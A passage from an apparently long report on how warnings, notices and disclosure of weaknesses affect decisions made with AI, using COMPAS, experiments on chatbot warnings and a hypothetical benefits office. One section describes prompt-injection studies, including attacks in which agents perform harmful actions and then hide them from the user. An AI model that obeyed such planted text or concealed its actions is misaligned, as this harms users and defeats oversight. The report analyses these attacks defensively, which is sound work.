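For some of the files, she could record her own view before seeing the model's score. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends a similar first assessment for doctors who use AI, along with simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It presents both as sensible precautions but does not test them.

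At five minutes a file, the session would take about three and a half hours, roughly as long as the half-day course that many offices would otherwise buy. It would not measure her ability precisely, because with only four missed frauds, one lucky guess changes her hit rate by 25 percentage points. The office would also have to guess when to repeat the session, because the experiments cover a few hours or days, a week at most, and she may go months without seeing a forged letter. Each repeat would need new files, since she will remember the forgeries that fooled her.

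## Do written warnings and notices change decisions?

A written warning costs much less than a half-day course, and lawmakers can require the same wording everywhere. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that people make much use of the disclosures that laws require. Researchers have tested this using warnings that an American court ordered for judges.

### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime, based on the person's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rates from one to ten a person's risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general,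 and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned this when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the tool's developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups, not him, and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, and he could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The court thought that the scores gave judges useful extra information, which they could disregard, and that counting sex made the predictions more accurate.

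The court also set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list the limits in writing, along with five cautions:

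- The developer has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
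- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But none of them includes an error rate or describes the kind of person the tool tends to score wrongly. The court quoted such a description from the corrections department's own guidance in its opinion, but left it out of the warnings. According to the guidance, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even with no violent offence. A judge could check a file for these characteristics in a minute.

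Loomis's report had already warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited them. The Supreme Court treated the warning as evidence that the judge knew the scores' limits. It could also have taken the episode as a sign that the warning had not worked, although the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

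### Two experiments with the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 laypeople in the US, all with jury experience, to make bail decisions in fifty past cases with the help of a machine's predictions. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but did not change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

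People can change their estimates without changing their decisions because a bail decision has only two outcomes. Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 50 per cent. If a warning lowers her estimate for one defendant from 70 to 62 per cent, she has taken the warning seriously, but she still refuses bail. The warning can change her decision only for defendants whose risk she already put close to 50 per cent.

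Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings work. They rewrote them in plain language and told participants how inaccurate the predictions were, but the results were essentially the same. Showing participants the prediction before they had decided on their own made no difference to the bail decisions, and neither did including more violent crimes. Feedback on each decision, with a reward for being right, had a small effect that could easily be due to chance. Participants became clearly less likely to follow the advice only when the researchers added strong graphical warnings, and they then followed it less where it was closer to the truth.

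When advice on a yes-or-no question is right more than half the time, a warning that makes people reject some of it at random is worse than a warning with no effect, because it makes their decisions less accurate. Suppose the advice is right in 35 of 50 cases, so someone who follows all of it makes 35 correct decisions. If a frightening warning makes her reject ten pieces of advice at random, about seven of them will have been right and three wrong, so she makes about 31 correct decisions. If she mostly rejects good advice, say eight right pieces and two wrong ones, she makes 29.

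A separate online experiment used only the caution about minority offenders. The researchers paid 225 people to read short profiles of 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict who would commit another crime within two years. Participants earned a bonus if they were right more than 65 per cent of the time.

| What participants saw (75 in each group) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
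| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, COMPAS score and caution | 53.5% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65 per cent of the time, so everyone would have done better by copying it. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution.

Accuracy may be too blunt a measure of the caution's effect, because the score itself had not measurably changed accuracy and so left the caution little to correct. In a follow-up, the researchers lowered the COMPAS scores by three points for one group of participants and raised them by three for another. The group shown lowered scores rated defendants 3.88 out of ten on average, while the group shown raised scores rated the same defendants 5.96, so the scores clearly affected their judgement. The follow-up did not include the caution,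 so we cannot tell from it whether a warning would have weakened that influence.

### What laypeople can show about judges

Neither experiment involved a judge. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) explain why they chose laypeople for an earlier bail experiment. Judges differ in their experience with such tools, the cases they have handled and the attitudes of their local courts, and any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. Random assignment evens out such differences more easily among laypeople.

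Such experiments are a good test of whether a warning's wording helps readers tell good predictions from bad ones. The Loomis cautions apparently do not, and legal training seems unlikely to change that, because the cautions are the same for every defendant. But a judge must explain the sentence and also hears from a defence lawyer, who can use the cautions to challenge a score. Participants who read a few lines about a stranger had neither of these reasons to reconsider.

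The only version that clearly changed decisions is the least like a courtroom. Judges rarely learn what happened to the people they sentenced or released, and never immediately after each decision, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge when discussing their own experiment. Judges also aren't paid for correct predictions.

Judges have reputations to protect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), lenient recommendations from an algorithm increased lenient decisions by bail judges by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer from blame when the algorithm has recommended release. A written warning might reduce that protection, because the judge would be relying on a score that came with a list of doubts. It might also increase it, because she could say she had considered them. An experiment with anonymous volunteers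 cannot settle this, because they have no reputations at stake.

Courts could test the effect of warnings themselves. In an American field experiment, researchers gave a judge a pretrial risk score only in randomly selected cases. Wisconsin's courts must include the cautions, but they could add the sentence about young, unemployed defendants to a random half of their reports and compare how judges treat high violence scores with and without it.

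### The reminder under the chat window

Many more people now see warnings about chatbots than about risk scores. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments on how people deal with false answers. It distinguishes between whether a warning makes people doubt an answer, whether it makes them check it, and whether it changes how much they rely on it. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but they have the weakest and most mixed effects.

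Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three invented patients, each with symptoms that fitted two diagnoses. After each choice, the students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Some also saw a prominent warning, in wording many ChatGPT users will recognise, that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 15.3 per cent for those who did not.

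The paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence. ChatGPT influenced the students so little that a warning could hardly have reduced its influence much further, and the confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds that they would change their minds. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial also measured whether students took advice, not whether they caught errors.

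Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to measuring that. They gave 400 people two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of beans. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it. The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from the first answer, and calculated

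appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

Someone who follows 60 per cent of the good advice and 40 per cent of the bad has a ratio of 1.5. If a warning halves both figures, to 30 and 20 per cent, the ratio is still 1.5. She has become more suspicious of all advice without getting better at telling good from bad.

The reminder significantly raised the ratio on the law school questions but not on the jars. Two more elaborate measures, highlighting the words the model was least sure of and hiding its final answer, did not significantly raise it on either task. The reminder's result on the law school questions is the best for a general warning in any of these experiments, and Blanchard and colleagues perhaps understate it by citing the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. But none of the measures significantly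 changed how many of people's final answers were correct. Participants got 46.1 per cent of the law school questions right, and would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had always sided with whoever was right, themselves or the model. Each participant answered only four questions, typically in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

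More detailed warnings do not necessarily help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Labels that described this behaviour and its effects changed what people thought of the chatbot, but no label made them less open to its advice. The paper suggests that people may accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects themselves, and that a label can give readers a false sense of understanding, which would work against laws that aim to produce understanding.

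Even a warning that lowers trust has a drawback. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots did worse when the chatbot's answer was wrong but better when it was right. A reminder under every answer, if it works, lowers trust in the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

### Signals about one answer

A warning is more useful to readers when it applies to only some outputs. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. The descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted cues promising but say the evidence is limited. These cues are much more like the failure notice for the benefits office than the Loomis cautions are.

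An organisation can go further and mark each answer when someone has to decide whether to rely on it. The traffic lights and ratings that helped AI-trained doctors worked this way, but the doctors also saw a general accuracy figure, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. The experiment by Bo and colleagues suggests that such signals don't always work as intended. Their highlighting made people rely less on the model's bad advice on the law school questions, but on the jars it also made them hesitate over good advice.

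An uncertainty signal can also replace the checking it was meant to encourage. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that one fine-grained uncertainty signal made people consult outside sources less often, although they did not agree with the AI more. They seem to have treated the signal itself as a check. Many participants who tried to verify answers still failed to find and correct the errors, so prompting people to check is not enough if checking is too hard for them.

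Suppliers also often offer explanations to help people judge an output, but explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, highlighted in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none.

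A button that opens the hostel's letter would therefore probably help the benefits caseworker more than a fluent paragraph on why the claim looks suspicious.

### Whether a notice leads to an appeal

The people in these experiments were judging someone else's case or answering test questions. Researchers know much less about how a notice affects a person deciding whether to challenge the outcome of his own case.

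*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asks job seekers how much they value different protections in hiring. One hypothesis is that they value an independent bias audit less than human involvement, an appeal or a chance to opt out, because an audit offers no second look at their own application. Such a study can show employers which protections applicants want. But applicants who want a right to appeal may not use it, since someone who has just lost a job offer may be too discouraged to read the notice.

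*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes wide agreement that explanations should let people contest decisions, but finds that few scholars have spelled out what this means. It adds that a decision is harder to contest when a human made the final choice, because the person contesting it must also understand how that human used the machine's recommendation. The benefits claimant is in this position, since learning that his address affected the model's recommendation does not tell him why the caseworker agreed with it.

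*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research and regulation concentrate on people who do not know why a decision went against them. Others receive an explanation they cannot verify or challenge, or have evidence but nowhere to present it. A better-worded notice would not help either group much. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to tell claimants what further evidence would strengthen their case, what the deadlines are and which steps an appeal requires. It warns that such a system could drift into giving legal advice. None of these four works tested whether a notice makes people more likely to appeal.

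Notices may work better for claimants than warnings do for overseers. General warnings do not help the caseworker tell good flags from bad ones, but the man in the hostel already knows where he lives, so he can recognize a mistake about it if a notice shows him one.

### Revising the benefits-office notices

The invented office has a notice beside the caseworker's screen and a letter for the claimant, with one part for each of the four levels of disclosure. The experiments support some parts more than others.

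| Part | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Caseworker: 7 in 10 flags are wrong | Weak on its own. Telling people how inaccurate the predictions were did not change bail decisions. |
| Caseworker: shared addresses cause wrong flags, and how to recognise them | The best supported part, because descriptions of where a system fails have helped people catch errors. |
| Caseworker: find the letter or tenancy agreement | Probably useful, especially if the screen links to the document. |
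| Claimant: a model was used, and why it chose him | Needed to answer the right accusation, but an explanation can also make a wrong decision seem sound. |
| Claimant: about 1 in 3 stopped payments belong to someone honest | Untested as a way to prompt appeals. |
| Claimant: what to send, where and by when | No direct test either, but it asks the least of him. |

The 7-in-10 figure differs from the bail warnings because it applies to a model whose flags are mostly wrong. The bail predictions were usually right, so doubting them indiscriminately made decisions worse. She still cannot use the figure to decide which flags to dismiss, so the office should treat it as background.

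It could also move the entry on shared addresses from the notice to the screen, and show it only when the address is the main reason for a flag. The message would then appear on 100 of the month's 500 flags, and she would be less likely to stop noticing it. But she might take its absence as a sign that the other 400 flags are sound, when 255 of them are on honest claims. She might also dismiss flags that carry the message without opening the letters, and so miss the 5 fraudulent claims among those 100. The message should therefore ask her to check the document instead of telling her that the flag is probably wrong.

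The office could itself run the missing experiment on the claimant's letter. Everyone would receive the instructions for challenging the decision, but only a random half would also receive the paragraph on errors. At present, payments stop for 200 people each month, of whom 70 are honest, and half of those 70 appeal and win. If the extra paragraph raised that share to 65 per cent, the office would need to send about 1,800 letters, which would take nine months, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

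## Should people be told how a system can be manipulated?

The benefits office explains in its letter to the hostel resident that shared addresses often cause wrong flags. He can use this information to respond to the flag, but a fraud ring can use it to avoid being flagged. The same conflict arises whenever an organisation tells its staff, its customers or the public how someone could subvert its system.

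### Four kinds of manipulation

In *data poisoning*, an attacker puts misleading examples into the data a model learns from, as the fraud ring does when it files hundreds of small, tidy claims before the yearly retraining. The office may not find out for months, or ever, because the new model still works normally on everyone else's claims.

An *adversarial input* works on a model that has finished learning. The attacker changes a photograph, scan or other input so that the model misreads it, and a person often would not notice the change. A caseworker and the office's software could read different dates on the same scanned letter.

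Prompt injection works on AI models that follow written instructions. The attacker does not need access to the user's conversation with the model. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to place text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a database record. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out a harmful action and concealed it. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent against the least resistant. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which few real attackers can, but even at 0.5 per cent an attacker could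 expect one success in 200 tries.

Gaming a system needs no technical skill. The law professors Bambauer and Zarsky explain in *The Algorithm Game* (2018) that a model usually estimates something it cannot observe, such as a person's health, from a *proxy* that it can, such as her step count. Strapping her fitness tracker to the dog is gaming because it raises the count without improving her health, whereas taking up running to please her insurer is not. They use the word neutrally and count many respectable habits as gaming, such as taking a crash course for a university entrance test.

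### What the security standards require

The UK government intended its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as the basis for an international standard. That December, ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, turned it into one. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, keeps most of the British wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

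Both texts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even the requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow the text or agreed to do so in a contract.

| Principle | What organisations have to do | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | Include AI security in staff training, keep it up to date and fit it to each role | Shall |
| 1. Awareness | Require all staff to stay aware of the latest AI threats and vulnerabilities | Shall |
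| 1. Awareness | Send updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters | Should |
| 4. Human responsibility | Build in the means for human oversight, and make outputs easy for people to assess | Should |
| 4. Human responsibility | Where human oversight serves to control a risk, build and maintain technical measures so that it reduces the risk | Shall |
| 4. Human responsibility | Tell users which uses are prohibited | Should |
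| 10. Communication | Give users guidance that covers limitations and potential failure modes | Shall |
| 10. Communication | Tell users about security updates and explain them clearly | Shall |
| 10. Communication | Help users and "affected entities" during and after a security incident | Should |

Principle 1 would help the benefits caseworker because it fits the training to her role. Requiring all staff to keep up with the latest threats is less realistic, because they would probably stop reading a weekly bulletin about attacks on systems they never use.

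Principle 4 partly addresses Green's complaint that organisations cite a human reviewer as a safeguard without checking that the safeguard works. An organisation can choose not to have human oversight, but if it relies on oversight to control a risk, it has to support that oversight with technical measures and verify them.

Principle 10 explicitly mentions failure modes, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act and the US memorandum on federal agencies. It does much less for claimants, who appear only in the recommendation on security incidents, as "affected entities". Both texts define these entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by a system or its decisions. Read literally, this excludes the man whose benefits the office has stopped. It may be a drafting mistake, but the European standard carried it over from the British code.

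Principle 3 contains the requirement that conflicts most directly with secrecy. If a developer cannot resolve a security threat, it shall tell the organisations that use the system, and they shall tell their users. The message should describe the risks, their possible effects and what to do about them. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate, since it worked on all 13 models in the competition. But "users" includes consumers as well as employees, so the supplier of a public chatbot can hardly tell its users about a weakness without also telling everyone who might exploit it. Neither text sets a limit on how much detail to disclose.

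The AI Act addresses manipulation mainly by regulating the product. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection, although a hidden instruction is arguably an input designed to make the model go wrong. Nor does it require anyone to teach the caseworker about these attacks. Her office learns of the risks through Article 13, which requires the supplier's instructions to cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity, but claimants have no corresponding right to this information.

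### When secrecy helps the defender

If a supplier describes a weakness in enough detail for customers to guard against it, an attacker may be able to use the same description to exploit it. The attacker may also act faster than customers, who have to read the notice, decide what to do and find someone to do it.

Evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with flaws whose details went to a limited audience. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after someone had reported the flaw. Because the study compares two kinds of disclosure, it supports telling fewer people at first but doesn't support keeping flaws secret from everyone.

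Computer security experts have a slogan that there is no security through obscurity, while Second World War posters warned that loose lips sink ships. In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. His model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, has two variables. One is how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders, by teaching them to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it.

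| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell selected defenders | Military: keep it secret |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may stop the first soldiers to reach it, but those who follow will know where it is. Attackers can probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times with almost no effort and learn from every attempt, so designers cannot rely on keeping the defences secret for long. His model includes a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack, which *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) discusses.

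The fraud ring can probe the benefits office in much the same way. Suppose it files 20 claims from one address and 20 from separate addresses, and the office stops 8 payments in the first group and 1 in the second. The ring has probably discovered the address trigger without reading anyone's letter. This is riskier than probing a firewall, because every false claim is a crime that could lead to an arrest. But a large ring would be filing claims anyway, so it would learn this without taking any extra risk.

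Swire concludes that secrecy suits an army, which knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve their defences. Disclosure is more useful when the defenders are numerous outsiders whom nobody can order to act or reach without also reaching the attackers. The benefits office is in both positions, because it can identify and instruct its caseworkers but cannot send a letter only to honest claimants.

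Researchers who publish attacks on AI models usually argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a study of prompt injection, gives two reasons in its ethics statement. Attackers already control the documents and web pages they own, so a list of attack types mainly helps defenders check what they have overlooked. The test attacks also fit one simulated environment, so an attacker would have to redesign them for a real one. Both points are reasonable, although people whose careers depend on publishing have an interest in believing them. They apply better to a list of attack types than to a working attack on a product that thousands of offices use.

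### Gaming a hiring screen

Organisations also cite gaming as a reason for secrecy. Bambauer and Zarsky list secrecy as one way an algorithm's designer can respond to gaming, along with changing the model often, adding more data or randomness, and using proxies that people cannot easily alter. They give the example of US police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways. Officers looked for a car key alone on its ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener, all of which couriers can quickly change once they know about them. The police cannot keep such reasons secret, because the US Constitution requires them to explain most stops and searches. They can instead use sniffer dogs or watch bridges that couriers cannot easily avoid.

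Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that organisations exaggerate the threat of gaming. To game an algorithm, a person needs to know which of her characteristics it uses and roughly how it combines them. She must also be able to change those characteristics, the better result must be worth the effort and expense, and the change must not make her more deserving of that result. Many disclosures leave at least one of these conditions unmet. Telling a short applicant that a warehouse prefers tall shelf-stackers does not make her taller, but it lets her argue that the bottom shelves need filling too. Telling borrowers that paying on time raises their credit score mostly encourages them to pay on time.

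Suppose an employer's screening software gives each CV 5 points for every keyword it contains, and the pass mark is 60. An unqualified applicant who scores 50 can pass by adding two keywords. If the employer publishes the keywords, scores will soon depend almost entirely on whether applicants have read the list.

A qualified applicant might score only 55 because she wrote "paid the staff" instead of "payroll". If she learns the keywords, she passes too, which corrects the software's mistake. Cofone and Strandburg count this as a benefit to society, even when she changes her CV only to raise her score. Keeping the keywords secret stops the unqualified applicant but also denies the qualified one an interview.

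Secrecy is also hard to keep, because recruiters talk and agencies sell advice. If the employer responds to gaming by raising the pass mark to 70, an applicant who earned 65 points honestly and never heard about the keywords now fails. Bambauer and Zarsky expect richer and better-educated people to have the advantage in most such cases, because gaming takes information, time and money.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest disclosing which characteristics an algorithm uses but not how much each one counts, as banks and credit bureaus do. That would not protect the keyword screen. An applicant can easily add keywords, and each one can only raise her score, so she does not need to know that it is worth 5 points. Their advice works better for a model that combines many characteristics in ways that are hard to predict, where a change that helps in one respect may hurt in another.

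They also recommend replacing weak proxies, which would solve the employer's problem. The employer could instead score a work sample in which applicants find the errors in a payroll spreadsheet. It could tell everyone what it scores, because an applicant who practises finding payroll errors gets better at the job. She could still have a friend or a chatbot do the exercise, so the employer would need to supervise it, but keeping the scoring secret would not prevent that either. A work sample costs more to run than a keyword search, which may be the real reason some employers prefer secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg warn that organisations can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide weak proxies, bias or corner-cutting.

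The benefits office can estimate how much fraud it would miss by disclosing the address trigger. The trigger produces 100 flags a month, 5 of them on fraudulent claims. If every fraudster behind those claims read the letter and moved to a separate address, the office would lose at most 5 of the 150 frauds the model now catches. In exchange, the people behind the other 95 flags would have a better chance of answering them. The loss could be higher if fraudsters elsewhere now share addresses less because they fear detection, but those fraudsters must already suspect the trigger, so they would learn little from the letter.

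### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a company finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It tells the government first, then announces that the weakness exists and that certain newer standards do not have it. It withholds its method and the names of the affected algorithms.

Other organisations can switch to the newer standards without knowing how the attack works, so publishing the method would help attackers far more than most defenders. But if the method is withheld, a bank deciding which systems to replace first would learn very little, and it would have to take the company's word that the weakness exists unless someone independent had checked.

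Keeping a flaw secret is harder when many people have to work on the fix. For example, if researchers privately report a serious flaw in software that runs millions of websites, word could leak before the fix is ready.

The leak would leave website owners worst off, because they would know about the danger but could do little except take their sites offline. But the flaw might not have stayed secret for long anyway. If the researchers found it with the help of an AI model, an attacker with a similar model might find it too. As models improve, suppliers will probably have less time to fix a secret flaw before someone else discovers it.

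Thieves might also spend months studying a company, then hijack its AI assistant and use it to reach customers' accounts. Employees who had heard only that the assistant makes mistakes might take its odd behaviour for another mistake. An organisation that adopts an AI assistant therefore has to tell its staff that an outsider could take control of the assistant, though this warning might not be enough to stop such patient thieves.

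### Who should learn what

Different audiences should get different levels of detail. A sensible rule is to give each group the information it can act on, unless an attacker would gain more from it than the group would. For the benefits office, this leads to three tiers of detail.

| Who | What they would learn | What they would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public and claimants | What the model predicts, where its data come from, how often it is wrong and how to challenge a decision; for each claimant, the main reason for his own flag | Exact weights and thresholds; the signs that staff use to detect tampering |
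| Operators | Specific failure modes, signs of tampering relevant to their role, threats that the supplier cannot fix, and whom to alert | Working instructions for an attack |
| Regulator | Weights, thresholds, the results of test attacks, unfixed weaknesses, and the reasons for keeping anything secret | Nothing relevant |

Cofone and Strandburg supply most of the argument for the public tier. Disclosing what a model was designed to predict does not help anyone game it, because people cannot change that choice, but it does allow public debate. If the model turned out to predict which claims past caseworkers had stopped, instead of which claims were fraudulent, an advice centre could object that the model was repeating the caseworkers' mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg also think it is usually safe to show people the data an organisation holds about them, which lets them correct errors.

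The operator tier is the least secure. An office with 40 caseworkers cannot keep a secret as well as an army can, and a fraud ring could bribe a caseworker or apply for a job there. The office should therefore assume that attackers will eventually read anything it gives to all its staff. It should describe the signs of manipulation but leave out instructions for any attack that would work immediately. A caseworker who knows that a summary may omit part of a file can guard against this without knowing how to write the hidden instruction that causes it.

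The regulator tier exists because an organisation should not be the only judge of whether its secrets are necessary. In case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets by having an authority or a court examine the disputed material. A regulator could also set an expiry date for each secret. Once the supplier has fixed a flaw and its customers have had time to install the fix, the details help future designers and are of little use to attackers. The regulator tier works only if its staff can understand the material and protect it, since a central store of unfixed weaknesses would attract thieves.

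### Does awareness protect anyone?

Principle 1 of the ETSI standard is based on the assumption that staff who know about a threat are harder to fool. Hospitals, banks and universities have acted on this assumption for years by training people against *phishing*, in which an attacker's email tricks the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system. The hospital randomly divided the staff into five groups and, over eight monthly rounds in 2023, sent each employee simulated phishing emails drawn from ten messages. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link immediately saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about that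 email. In the fifth, people who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, 1.7 percentage points fewer of the trained employees clicked. The gain was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
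| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training helped most with the fake email that hardly anyone believed, and did almost nothing against the one about holidays. Attackers can choose the subject, so an organisation should judge its training by how well it works against the emails that are harder to spot. In the first month 9.7 per cent of staff clicked on a fake email, but by the eighth month 56 per cent had done so at least once, so avoiding one fake email did little to show that an employee would avoid the next.

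A gain of 1.7 points would prevent about 340 clicks each time an attacker emailed the whole hospital. That helps if each click does separate damage, but often an attacker needs only one. If he emails a department of 20 people who each have a 10 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one will click is 88 per cent. If training reduces each person's chance to 8.3 per cent, the attacker's chance of success is still 82 per cent.

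The hospital also required every employee to take a security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and whether they clicked. Since everyone had to take the course, the result doesn't show how an untrained workforce would have done, but it suggests that the course gave no extra protection in the weeks after people finished it, when they should have remembered it best.

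Defenders of training can reply that most employees hardly received any. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fall for a later email than those who were offered one but did not finish it. The employees who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because finishing a plain page of text brought no such benefit. But an interactive exercise takes more patience, so the people who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a page of text. Employees who completed several plain pages did worse with each additional one, perhaps because only people who keep falling for the emails are shown that many.

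The control-room students, by contrast, learned from encountering a failure. The hospital's staff encountered one too, but they were busy with something else and could close the page. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training at another organisation, concludes that such training works mainly as a periodic reminder, because employees rarely read the content. It describes phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge, and finds that forcing people to take the training does not help. An organisation could therefore send short, periodic reminders instead of paying for a course.

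The hospital researchers would focus on technical measures instead. According to HR Dive, they recommend two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and password managers that work only on the correct website. Both measures protect employees who have already been fooled.

Prompt injection may be harder for people to spot than phishing, because the deceptive text is addressed to the machine and the caseworker sees only what the assistant writes afterwards. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tests four models with attacks designed to make the assistant carry out the attacker's instruction, then return to the user's task and give an answer with no visible trace of the attack. The experiment did not include users, so it does not show how often a trained user would become suspicious, but training cannot help a caseworker find signs of an attack in an answer that contains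 none.

The caseworker can still compare the summary with the file, and the office can decide in advance when she has to. The office can also limit the damage from a hidden instruction. Principle 2 of the ETSI standard requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. If the assistant can summarise a file but cannot mark it as complete or release a payment, a hidden instruction can still mislead the caseworker, but it cannot cause either action without her.

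Awareness may help people report attacks more than it helps them resist them. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training employees after a simulated attack did not make them more resistant and could make them more vulnerable. But employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new attacks quickly, and they kept reporting over a long period without overloading the security staff.

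If caseworkers know how a system can be manipulated, an office needs only one of them to report an attack, just as a phisher needs only one recipient to be fooled. Suppose a fraud ring sends doctored documents to 40 caseworkers, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing something odd and reporting it. If they judge independently and know whom to tell, the chance of at least one report is more than 98 per cent. Someone must also read the report before the payments go out.

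## How could compliance be tested and enforced?

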